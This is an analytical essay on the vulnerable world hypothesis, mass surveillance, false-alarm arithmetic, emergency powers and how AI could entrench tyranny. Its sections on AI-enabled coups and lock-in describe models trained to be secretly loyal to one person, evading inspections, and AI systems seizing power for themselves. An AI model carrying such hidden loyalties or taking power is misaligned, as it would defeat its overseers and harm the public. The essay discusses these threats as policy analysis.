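Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and they call for different remedies.

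| Type | How the devastation happens | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by using a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight harm | A far worse version of global warming | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
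| 0 | Nobody intends harm, but the technology hides a danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Greater caution by everyone able to try it |

Milder remedies might work against particular dangers, but Bostrom argues that none works in general. Censorship only delays rediscovery, governments cannot restrict access to ingredients that are already widely available, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

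Bostrom also expects little from changing people's motives. Halving the number of would-be attackers prevents a disaster only if the full group was large enough to cause it and the remaining half is too small. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. If the number is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on for each tenfold range, halving the group helps only if the number falls within a span about 0.3 of a range wide (the base-10 logarithm of 2). If the possible numbers span three to six ranges, halving the group lowers the risk by 5% to 10%, the figures he gives.

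The remaining options are preventive policing and global governance. Some dangers would require both, since a pandemic could begin in a single country that refused to monitor its citizens.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He offers it as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, without deciding whether other reasons outweigh it. He thinks people already know about the downsides, such as the help that surveillance gives to despots and the loss of competition between states, so he mentions them only briefly.

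However, Bostrom argues against waiting for proof. A reliable system for watching everyone would take years to build, but within days of a new scientific result's publication, a blogger might explain how to misuse it. A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but a worse government could later switch it on. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and thinks the risk might be worth taking.

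### A tag for everyone

To show what intensive surveillance might look like, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck. Its cameras and microphones upload encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the feed and may ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and programs monitor the officers.

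Bostrom supposes that the price of this system might fall to $140 per person per year, which he writes would be less than 1% of world output. For today's 8.3 billion people, it comes to about $1.16 trillion, just under 1% of an output of roughly $120 trillion. He does not present the $140 as an estimate of what the system costs.

In March 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calculated in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that AI could examine one frame every ten seconds from each of the 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States for about $30 billion a year, or roughly $300 per camera. He assumed that each frame takes 1,000 tokens, the units in which AI models process data, and that a million tokens cost ten cents.

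At that price, $140 would buy one picture every 22 seconds, with nothing left over for sound, the tag or the officers. One picture every second would cost about $3,150 per person, which adds up to more than a fifth of world output. But if AI of a given ability keeps getting ten times cheaper each year, as Patel expects, the same analysis would cost about $32 per person in two years, and Bostrom's figure would no longer look optimistic.

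### What governments can already do

A shortage of staff used to limit government surveillance more than a shortage of information did. In the late 1980s, the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees for a population of 16 million. At the same ratio, the United States would need nearly two million. AI removes much of this limit. Profiling millions of people was once computationally impractical but no longer is, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (Nazzaro, 2026).

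Much of the information is already for sale. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) points out that American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless by itself, but AI can combine them into a picture of each person's life, across the whole population.

Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on "any lawful use" and declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic lost its contract and sued. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked to file a brief supporting Anthropic, which described how much data the government collects and the dangers of applying AI to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026). In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026),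 Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center instead calls on Congress to stop agencies from buying data from brokers without a warrant, and from making warrantless use of data they collect on Americans while spying on foreigners.

A company's refusal may not stop the government for long. Patel expects free models that anyone can run to be capable of this work a year or so after the leading models are.

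Existing surveillance is far from the freedom tag. Cameras and purchased records cover streets, shops and websites, but someone growing a virus at home would show up only indirectly, perhaps through an unusual purchase. Existing surveillance does, however, reach people who threaten nobody. American police can search a national network of license-plate cameras run by Flock Safety, and Techdirt reports that Texas police used it to look for someone who may have been seeking an abortion. Several cities have paused or canceled their contracts after public protests. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that almost everyone opposes, but police can use the cameras that help them find a bomber to look for anyone else.

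### Eight million false alarms

Suppose one person in a million is plotting mass murder, or 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people. A detector that catches 99% of them finds 7,920 and misses 80. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it flags about 8 million innocent people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a plotter, even though the detector is right about 99.9% of the people it examines.

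If the police arrested everyone on the list, they would jail about a thousand innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred. He also mentions locking up anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting such an attack. The chance after a single flag is only 0.1%, too low for either standard. To meet them, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, and the police would still jail nearly 800,000 innocent people.

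A flag could still justify a closer look. The next table shows what happens if the police check the remaining suspects again, using equally accurate tests whose errors are independent.

| Checks | Innocent people still under suspicion | Plotters still under suspicion | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 million | 7,920 | 80 |
| Two | 8,000 | 7,841 | 159 |
| Three | 8 | 7,762 | 238 |

After two checks, about half the remaining suspects are plotters, and after three, nearly all are. But each check also clears some real plotters, and even the 80 missed at the start could cause a catastrophe.

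In practice, different tests would tend to make the same mistakes. Every program that checks purchases would flag a chemistry teacher who buys alarming materials for her lessons. If 1% of the 8 million had a similarly innocent and lasting reason for looking suspicious, 80,000 would stay under suspicion however often the police ran the same kind of test. To clear the teacher, an officer would need new information, perhaps from a visit to the school.

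Officers do not always check a face match before acting on it, and those who simply trust the software add no second check. British police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and that some acted on matches without enough further inquiry, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report. The software was also more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that police in Jacksonville made wrongful arrests after treating possible matches as sufficient grounds.

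Some systems have a much lower false-alarm rate than 0.1%. A five-month trial in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces and led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). Officers approached all nine wrongly flagged people but arrested none of them. The police put the error rate at 0.00065%, though Civil Liberties Australia disputes their method. At that rate, scanning 8 billion people would produce about 52,000 false alarms, or six or seven for each plotter.

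However, those cameras compared faces with a list from police databases, which is easier than detecting an intention. A plotter with no record would not be on the list. A program to detect intentions would have to be trained on examples of people preparing for mass murder, and there are few.

The freedom tag would also check people constantly. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of them each day, it would raise 8 million false alarms, and an innocent person could expect one about every three years. If each review took ten minutes, about 170,000 officers on duty could handle them all. The world could easily afford the officers, but the public would have to endure nearly three billion mistaken reviews a year.

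The police would make fewer mistakes if they watched fewer people. Among a million people with access to dangerous laboratory equipment, the same detector would wrongly flag about a thousand, and investigators could talk to all of them. This favors some of Bostrom's narrower suggestions, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories and leaving DNA manufacture to a few closely monitored companies. But these measures help only while an attack requires something scarce.

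Mass arrests might even create plotters. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism drives some of its victims to want destruction. The effect is not established, as his main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. But even if only one in a thousand of 8 million wrongly arrested people reacted this way, there would be 8,000 new plotters, as many as at the start.

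### Is the world really vulnerable?

Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that he had not yet seen data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend and had not found a strong one. The deadliest weapons had become far more lethal, but a nuclear bomb was about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47, and it required a large support team.

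The data are a good reason to doubt that the danger has been growing steadily, but they are much weaker evidence about the risk of a sudden discovery. A world could be vulnerable without any warning in its history, as the physicist Michael Nielsen illustrates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Nobody there would ever have seen a fire. Once its scientists understood enough chemistry, anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark might be able to set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations for this example.

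Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme scenarios in which more government saves the world are hard to weigh against equally extreme ones in which it ruins the world. He thinks Bostrom should have looked for new dangers of government as well as new benefits. The monitoring system is one such danger, because an AI that saw through everyone's cameras and could send armed officers would be a disaster if it malfunctioned or someone stole control of it.

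Defenders of open science answer Bostrom differently, arguing that dangerous inventions usually have antidotes, so the world should invent more, and faster. If many researchers work at once, they argue, an antidote is more likely to arrive before the danger or with it. If the danger comes first, faster progress shortens the wait for the antidote.

Suppose an antidote arrives four years after a weapon, and each year without it carries a 20% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%. If science went ten times faster, the gap would shrink to about five months and the risk to about 9%. But if factories and hospitals then needed another two years to distribute the antidote, the risk would be about 41%. Faster science also can't close the gap for a weapon that has no antidote, and Bostrom suspects that nuclear weapons may be one.

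Ćirković would rather identify dangerous inventions before anyone makes them. He proposes mapping possible technologies and how they depend on each other, so that governments could avoid the most dangerous lines of research. The map would be useful for dangers that follow from known science, but it would also show attackers what to pursue.

*Superintelligence and the future of governance* (Torres, 2019) is more pessimistic about policing. Torres argues that the technologies that give small groups new ways to attack also weaken the state's ability to enforce any law. More surveillance would not help a state that could no longer act on what it saw. Torres sees only one plausible escape, a world authority run by a friendly superintelligence. That remedy would be drastic and perhaps irreversible, and the loss of state power it is meant to address has not happened.

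Nielsen explores a less drastic option, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". It would suppress catastrophic dangers while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have today. A literal mathematical proof is impossible, so the guarantee would rest on very strong safeguards. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet seems to do much less harm. He thinks surveillance could be much improved, because most past surveillance had little outside oversight. However, he has not designed such a system, and even one run by perfectly honest people would face the false-alarm problem.

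### Protection that does not watch people

Vaccines and secure software protect people without anyone having to identify the attacker. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, wants to develop such defenses faster than the means of attack, without giving more power to central authorities. He calls this "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralized and democratic, among other things. In *d/acc* (2025), he uses the freedom tag as an example of the centralized control he wants to avoid, because central authorities are often a source of danger themselves.

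Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Filters already clean the air in most buildings, pocket testers detect the new virus, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from public instructions within weeks. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If clean air halves that to 1.5, and masks and tests prevent 40% of the remaining infections, each case leads to 0.9 new ones and the outbreak dies out. In Buterin's story, the outbreak can be stopped if 60% of people follow basic precautions.

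Mistakes also do much less harm. If an air tester wrongly detects a virus, someone wears a mask for an afternoon, but if a system wrongly identifies someone as a plotter, an innocent person might go to prison. Filters and vaccines also work against natural diseases and laboratory accidents, because they do not depend on guessing anyone's intentions.

But markets supply too little protection when much of the benefit goes to people who did not buy it, as Nielsen points out. A company that filters the air in its offices also protects its workers' neighbors. Governments could subsidize air filters or tax dangerous products. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* makes the related objection that Buterin's plan relies on builders sticking to his principles for generations, while incentives tend to shape what a culture values.

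The objection Buterin himself finds most compelling is that there may not be enough time. Half a century might be enough to install defenses everywhere, but superintelligence could arrive within a few years. Even when a defense already exists, as it does for the weaknesses in cryptography found in 2026, installing it takes time.

Buterin would first make people legally liable for the harm their AI does. He would extend this liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, so that they have a reason to secure it. If liability were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could be built to stop working unless three international bodies approved their use each week, while consumer computers would be exempt. Cutting compute might give people time to install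 defenses against a dangerous AI, but it would do little about a virus that people already knew how to make.

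## How temporary control can become lasting tyranny

Governments usually justify powers such as mass surveillance by pointing to an emergency, and they may keep the powers after it ends. At worst, temporary control could become lasting tyranny in stages. A government takes new powers to deal with a threat, and agencies and companies that depend on those powers grow. The government then uses the powers to weaken its opponents until nobody can remove it. Finally, the events that usually end a tyranny, such as a revolt, a coup or the ruler's death, no longer end it. Most emergencies stop well short of this, but AI could make the later stages easier.

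The social shocks of a singularity may be a real threat, and doing too little about them could also bring a tyrant to power. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Dorrell quotes, observes that the worst dictators of the twentieth century took over soon after its years of fastest change.

### Why emergency powers linger

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. According to Econlib's summary, the government added taxes, spending programs and regulatory powers in each crisis. It gave up much of the increase afterwards but never all of it, a pattern Higgs called the ratchet effect.

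US federal spending rose from about 10% of economic output in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% by 1948. But some wartime measures remained. About 4 million Americans paid income tax in 1939, and more than 40 million did in 1945. To collect from so many people, Congress made employers deduct the tax from wages, and they still do.

Powers linger partly because the people who benefit from them care more about keeping them than taxpayers care about ending them. If Congress closes an agency, its staff lose their jobs and its contractors lose business, while each taxpayer saves a few dollars. Higgs also stressed ideology, since people who have lived with a power for several years may come to think it normal. Governments can also easily revive old arrangements. In 1932 Congress modeled the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent to struggling banks, on an agency from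 the First World War.

In a formal statement of the ratchet theory, published by the Independent Institute, Higgs counts a crisis as causing a ratchet only if it leaves the government larger than it would have been at its earlier rate of growth. A government growing by 3% a year would be 34% larger after ten years without a crisis. If it is only 30% larger after a ten-year crisis, there has been no ratchet.

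The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without the crisis. Cowen objected that Sweden built a large government without fighting in either world war. In 2014 a commenter on Econlib replied that the wars were crises for Sweden too, and that its government shrank only partly after the second. Another pointed out that some big steps came before 1914, including the amendment that allowed a federal income tax. The result also depends on how government growth is measured. Federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, according to the Independent Institute. That was slower than population growth, but state and local employment rose much faster.

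Even if Higgs is right, a larger government becomes a tyranny only if people also lose the ability to take back its lingering powers. The US federal government does far more than it did in 1913, and Americans still vote presidents out.

### Do emergencies damage democracy?

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 to see whether they declined more often under a state of emergency. They measured democracy using ratings from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that surveys more than 3,000 experts. The ratings showed 54 episodes in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down (Lührmann and Rooney, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, Good Authority, 2019). They compared these episodes with records of declared emergencies and allowed for other influences, such as economic development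 and inequality.

"Autocratization by Decree" found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a democracy has a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, its chance under an emergency would be 3.5%, so most emergencies would still not lead to decline. But when serious decline did coincide with an emergency, 86% of the democracies eventually collapsed.

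The 75% figure is also uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of countries over the same years and put it at 59%. That version also compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. A president who already plans to weaken the courts has a good reason to declare an emergency, and violent unrest can lead to both an emergency and democratic decline. Some of the 75% may reflect democracies that were already failing and so declared more emergencies.

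Natural disasters offer a partial test of whether declaring an emergency weakens democracy, because no president chooses when an earthquake happens. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, found democratic decline after emergencies declared for man-made crises at home, but not after those declared for natural disasters. Courts and opposition parties made abuse less likely. The difference between the two kinds of emergency may arise because the democracies with man-made crises were already in trouble, or because a man-made crisis lets a leader treat opponents as the enemy. If the second explanation is right, an engineered pandemic would be more dangerous to democracy than a natural one, because people would look for someone to blame.

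The ease of declaring an emergency under the law also seems to affect how much harm it does. According to the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt, about nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions, and countries that adopt them almost never drop them. Their *Emergencies* (2021) found that emergencies did more harm to basic rights where governments could declare them more easily. Extra power for the executive did not seem to save lives either, as more people died in natural disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. They think the most plausible reason is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

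Governments can abuse emergency powers without breaking the law. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examines 853 emergency declarations and classes 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful.

### What happened to pandemic powers

In 2020 nearly every government took emergency powers at about the same time, in response to a pandemic that few of them had any part in causing. This makes the pandemic a better test than most emergencies of whether temporary control becomes lasting. Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz (2020) warned early on that democracy was at high risk of declining in 48 countries and at medium risk in another 34.

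Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic backsliding*, then tracked what 144 governments did. They did not count a lockdown as a violation of democratic standards unless it was indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or violently enforced. They scored seven kinds of violation:

- discrimination against particular groups
- breaches of rights that no emergency can suspend, such as freedom from torture
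- abusive enforcement
- measures without a time limit
- sidelining the legislature
- official disinformation
- restrictions on the media

A government could get up to two points for missing time limits and up to three for each of the others. Dividing the total by the maximum of 20 gives an index from 0 to 1.

The average fell from 0.24 in the spring of 2020 to 0.18 a year later, according to a policy brief by Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021). The number of governments with major violations fell from 37 to 19, and the number with none rose from 17 to 34. Elections recovered too. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that by early 2022 governments had postponed 80 elections but held about twice as many on time, and that most of the postponements came in the first few months.

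Most governments did not use the pandemic to establish lasting rule by decree, but Edgell and colleagues found that 43 countries still had emergency measures without a time limit in December 2020. The V-Dem data in the policy brief end in June 2021, too early to show what governments later did with those measures.

The violations did not seem to make people safer. Edgell and colleagues found no link between them and reported deaths from Covid-19. Governments that censor the press may also hide deaths, which would make harsh governments look more successful than they were, but even in the reported figures they did no better. However, the comparison cannot show how many people would have died if the same government had behaved differently.

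Courts helped end some of the abuses. In Lesotho the prime minister declared an emergency and dissolved parliament, but the High Court ruled the dissolution illegal the next month and parliament returned. Malawi's courts blocked a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature. Such checks can also do harm. *COVID-19 and democratic resilience* mentions courts that made governments withdraw quarantine and testing rules useful against the virus.

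El Salvador's courts ruled three times against President Nayib Bukele over arbitrary arrests. He defied them, and in May 2021 he orchestrated a purge of the judges.

### When opponents can no longer resist

Bukele's later career shows how one gain in power can lead to another. The new judges ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term, although the constitution had long seemed to forbid it. In March 2022, after a wave of gang murders, the legislature declared a 30-day state of exception and kept renewing it for years. The police arrested tens of thousands of people, killings fell steeply, and Bukele won reelection by a huge margin in 2024. The next year his allies abolished presidential term limits. Many Salvadorans welcomed the results, but they will have fewer ways to remove him if they change their minds.

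Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. After a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. During the emergency, Turkey adopted a new constitution that moved power to the president. The emergency ended in 2018, but by then Erdoğan could issue many decrees without declaring an emergency.

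Dagan and Benvenisty (2026), in *Autocratization and States of Emergency*, compared Turkey with Hungary, Venezuela, India and South Korea. They found that leaders in all five used emergency powers, or ordinary laws that worked similarly, to weaken democratic institutions. From 2015, for instance, Hungary's government extended one emergency after another, over migration, the pandemic and then the war in Ukraine. The researchers chose countries where democracy had already declined, so their study cannot show how often emergencies lead to decline. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of the study, many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

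India had recovered from an earlier emergency. Indira Gandhi suspended many freedoms in 1975 and had the constitution amended so that courts could not review her declaration of emergency. Two years later she called an election, lost it and left office, and the next government reversed the amendment.

In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to seize the National Assembly. Crowds gathered, parliamentary staff resisted, and some of the security forces hesitated. Legislators managed to meet and vote against martial law that night, and Yoon later lost his office. If the soldiers had all been machines that obeyed the president, none of them would have hesitated.

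### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

People who want to seize power illegally have always needed help, and anyone they ask might refuse or reveal the plot. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 accomplices, and each has a 0.5% chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the plot has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. With only 20 accomplices, the chance is about 90%.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could make most of the accomplices in a coup unnecessary. They describe three dangers. First, a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him even when he breaks the law. Second, someone at an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and the model might pass this loyalty on to successors it helped to build. An army or ministry could then install those successors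 without knowing about the loyalty. Third, a few people could have sole use of an AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

These dangers could also combine. A company's leaders might use a model only they can access to hide a secret loyalty in an AI system well enough to pass the government's inspections, then wait until the armed forces depended on that system.

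Nobody has carried out such a coup, and current AI could not do all the work. An agent that can write software for a day cannot patrol a city, so a plotter would still need people or a large force of capable robots. Civilian agencies may therefore be vulnerable before the armed forces are. A president could use AI to search millions of files for disloyal officials, or to replace tax agency staff who would have refused to harass his critics.

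*Liberty by Design*, an online book about governing with AI, describes people's ability to refuse or expose orders as an "implicit guardrail". This guardrail can fail, as it did in 1989, when Chinese soldiers killed hundreds of people, and perhaps many more, around Tiananmen Square, although some officers had refused to take part. A machine built to reject illegal orders might protect civilians better than a frightened conscript would, but that depends on who builds and controls it.

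### A state that needs its citizens less

Rulers also depend on people who never take part in politics. These people grow the food, fight the wars and pay the taxes, and a government that demands too much of them may face strikes, desertion or an empty treasury. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* by Carvalho (2025) argues that capable AI and robots would end this dependence, because a country's wealth and military strength would no longer rest on the size or skills of its population. Rulers would then have less reason to fund public schools or a basic income for people who had lost their jobs.

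A general strike can nearly halt an economy in which workers produce 60% of output, but it might do the government little harm if machines produce 95%. Taxes on machines and their owners would replace taxes on employment, which now provide about two-thirds of American government revenue. Rulers once made concessions out of fear of revolt, as Acemoglu and Robinson describe, but they would not need to if machines could put down any revolt.

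Oil states offer a rough comparison, because their governments can fund themselves from a resource that needs few workers. Many are autocracies that buy obedience with cheap fuel and public jobs. But Norway was a firmly established democracy before it found oil, and still is. Its voters already controlled the government, so they kept control of the oil money.

Democracies also pay pensions to millions of retired people, who have little economic leverage but do vote. Losing economic leverage would therefore not by itself turn a democracy into a tyranny, but it would leave citizens with few ways to put pressure on someone who cancelled elections.

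Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI might bring abundance and unprecedented freedom instead.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

China provides some direct evidence that AI helps an autocratic government keep control. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts, which showed when local police bought facial-recognition technology.

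The police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. Departments that had bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later and gave more of the new ones desk jobs, so machines were already replacing people on patrol to a small extent.

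It is harder to tell whether the technology prevented unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The economists got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but isn't controlled by the police. They worked out which local weather tended to go with unrest, particularly on days with unrest elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether such weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

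A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half.

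The contracts also helped the companies that won them. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more programs than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Many were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting.

Economists have often expected dictatorships to fall behind in technology because inventors fear that the state will seize what they build. In China's facial recognition industry, however, government spending on repression helped to pay for invention. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Facial recognition may also be a special case, because police departments are major customers and their data help companies improve the technology. A dictatorship might do much worse in fields where it is neither a large customer nor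 a source of data.

### How tyrannies have ended

Insiders are a greater danger to most dictators than protesters are. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups, while popular uprisings and public pressure for democracy removed about a fifth.

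In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked what would make a totalitarian regime last. Such regimes try to control almost every part of life. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, and their systems softened because later leaders did not share their convictions. Caplan concluded that succession was the main weakness of such regimes, and he thought technology might remove it. Medicine could keep a ruler alive much longer, and genetic or brain tests could keep doubters from rising to the top.

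The other weakness was that freer countries existed. They could defeat a totalitarian state in war, and they showed its people and leaders that life could be better. Many East Germans, for instance, watched West German television every evening. A totalitarian world government would have no freer neighbors. This is one reason to worry about proposals that rely on a world authority, whether to police dangerous inventions or to enforce a long pause in AI.

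Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He put the chance at only 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. He made clear that these were personal guesses, but they show that he feared a single world government much more than any particular technology.

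### The chance of lasting a century

If a regime has the same chance p of falling every year, then

chance of lasting t years = (1 − p)^t

Small differences in p become very large over time.

| Yearly chance of falling | Time until it has probably fallen | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.5% | 138 years | 61% | 0.7% |
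| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |

Suppose that the regime's 2% yearly chance of ending consists of 1.4 percentage points from coups, 0.4 from popular pressure and 0.2 from everything else, roughly in line with Svolik's count. If surveillance removed all popular pressure, the yearly chance would drop to 1.6%, and the regime would still have only a 20% chance of lasting a century. If the ruler could prevent coups as well, the yearly chance would drop to 0.2%, and the chance of lasting a century would rise to 82%. So AI that watches generals and ministers could do more to prolong a tyranny than AI that watches crowds.

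No real regime has a constant yearly risk of falling, and nobody would know the risk for a new kind of regime in advance. Suppose a new tyranny has a 10% chance of being durable, with a 0.1% risk of falling each year, and a 90% chance of being ordinary, with a 2% risk. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is then about 3.7%, almost all of which comes from the possibility that it is durable. That most past tyrannies fell within a few decades is therefore only limited reassurance if AI could create a more durable kind.

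### How AI could lock in a regime

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how a regime might bring its yearly risk of losing power close to zero. They argue that once AI can do everything people can, an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, provided no rival could overthrow it.

A lasting tyranny would first have to preserve its goals. People forget, die and disagree with their parents, but a computer can store a record of those goals in many places and repair damaged copies. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, and the computer restores the version that most copies share. The chance of an error falls to about 0.03% a year with three copies and about 0.001% with five, and adding more copies can make it as small as desired.

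Later generations can reinterpret a regime's founding rules even when the wording is preserved, as judges do with old constitutions. An institution run by AI could guard against this by keeping the original AI system and starting a fresh copy whenever it needed a ruling. If simulating a human brain became possible, it could even consult a copy of the founder.

A lasting tyranny would also need loyal enforcers. AI systems could do the work of police and soldiers, while other AI systems compared them with the original version and replaced any that had changed. This would solve the succession problem that Caplan thought so important, because the ruler could die without anyone with different convictions taking over.

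The argument depends on several things that may never happen. Someone would have to give an AI the intended goals, which researchers do not yet know how to do reliably. Perfect copying would also preserve any mistake in the original. An institution with strong rivals would have to change to keep up with them, or lose, so lock-in on this scale requires something close to world domination, or an agreement among the strongest powers to set up such an institution together. The same methods could preserve a democracy, but its founders would have to decide how much later generations could change.

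### Would AI make rulers less secure?

Some people think AI would put a tyrant in more danger. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it. He would have few people to keep it under control, since he would have used it to avoid needing people. If the AI's real goals differed from his, he would have made it very easy for it to take power for itself.

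A ruler's human rivals could benefit too. If AI reduces the number of accomplices a coup requires, it helps the head of the security service as well as the president. An army of identical machines might also share a flaw that lets one hacker disable the whole army or turn it against the ruler, whereas nobody could bribe every soldier in a human army at once.

AI may also give rulers bad advice. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that it is especially likely to mislead autocrats. People who fear the government hide what they think, so an AI trained on what they say and do will learn a false picture. Democracies have elections and a free press to expose such mistakes. The results from China suggest that AI can still help suppress local protests, but they do not show that it helps a government understand why people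 are angry.

These are good reasons to doubt that an AI-assisted dictator would be secure, but they give less reason to expect freedom. A general who took control of the AI systems could rule just as harshly, and AI systems that took power for themselves might be impossible to remove.

### Private tyrants

The tyrant might come from a company instead of a government. Carvalho expects governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals to exempt AI companies from many ordinary rules. The companies could then buy up much of the economy, including energy and transport. Once other businesses depended on their systems, the AI companies could punish a firm or a whole country by cutting off access, which for a country would be much like a national strike. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and people inside an AI company are in the best position to give a model a secret loyalty.

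Governments have armies and can seize a data center or cut its power. They also have less drastic ways to pressure a company. Anthropic, for example, lost its Defense Department contract after refusing the department's terms on surveillance. A company could ignore such pressure only if it had its own military power or if the government could not function without it.

Carvalho thinks the largest companies will become partners of the security services, so it may be hard to say whether the resulting power is public or private. An elected leader might provide the legal authority while the company provides the machines, and each would have a reason to protect the other from voters and courts. His forecast of concentrated power depends on the leading companies staying well ahead of competitors. The American lead over Chinese models, perhaps only 90 days in late 2026, is too short for lasting dominance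 at today's pace of progress. If progress became ten times as fast, a 90-day lead would equal about two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

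## How control can bring progress to a halt

Someone who has seized power has a reason to suppress inventions that might strengthen rivals. Progress can also stall in a free country, under rules that most people find reasonable. People who lose from a new technology may gain control of the rules. Regulators may become too cautious because the public blames them for accidents but not for benefits that never arrive. Surveillance may discourage people from doing anything unusual.

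### When the losers write the rules

In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (1996) argues that resistance to new technology is usually rational, because almost every invention makes someone worse off. In a market, a weaver who will lose his living to a machine can refuse to buy its cloth, but he cannot stop others from buying it. People in his position therefore try to move the decision to a court, a guild or a parliament, where they may have more influence.
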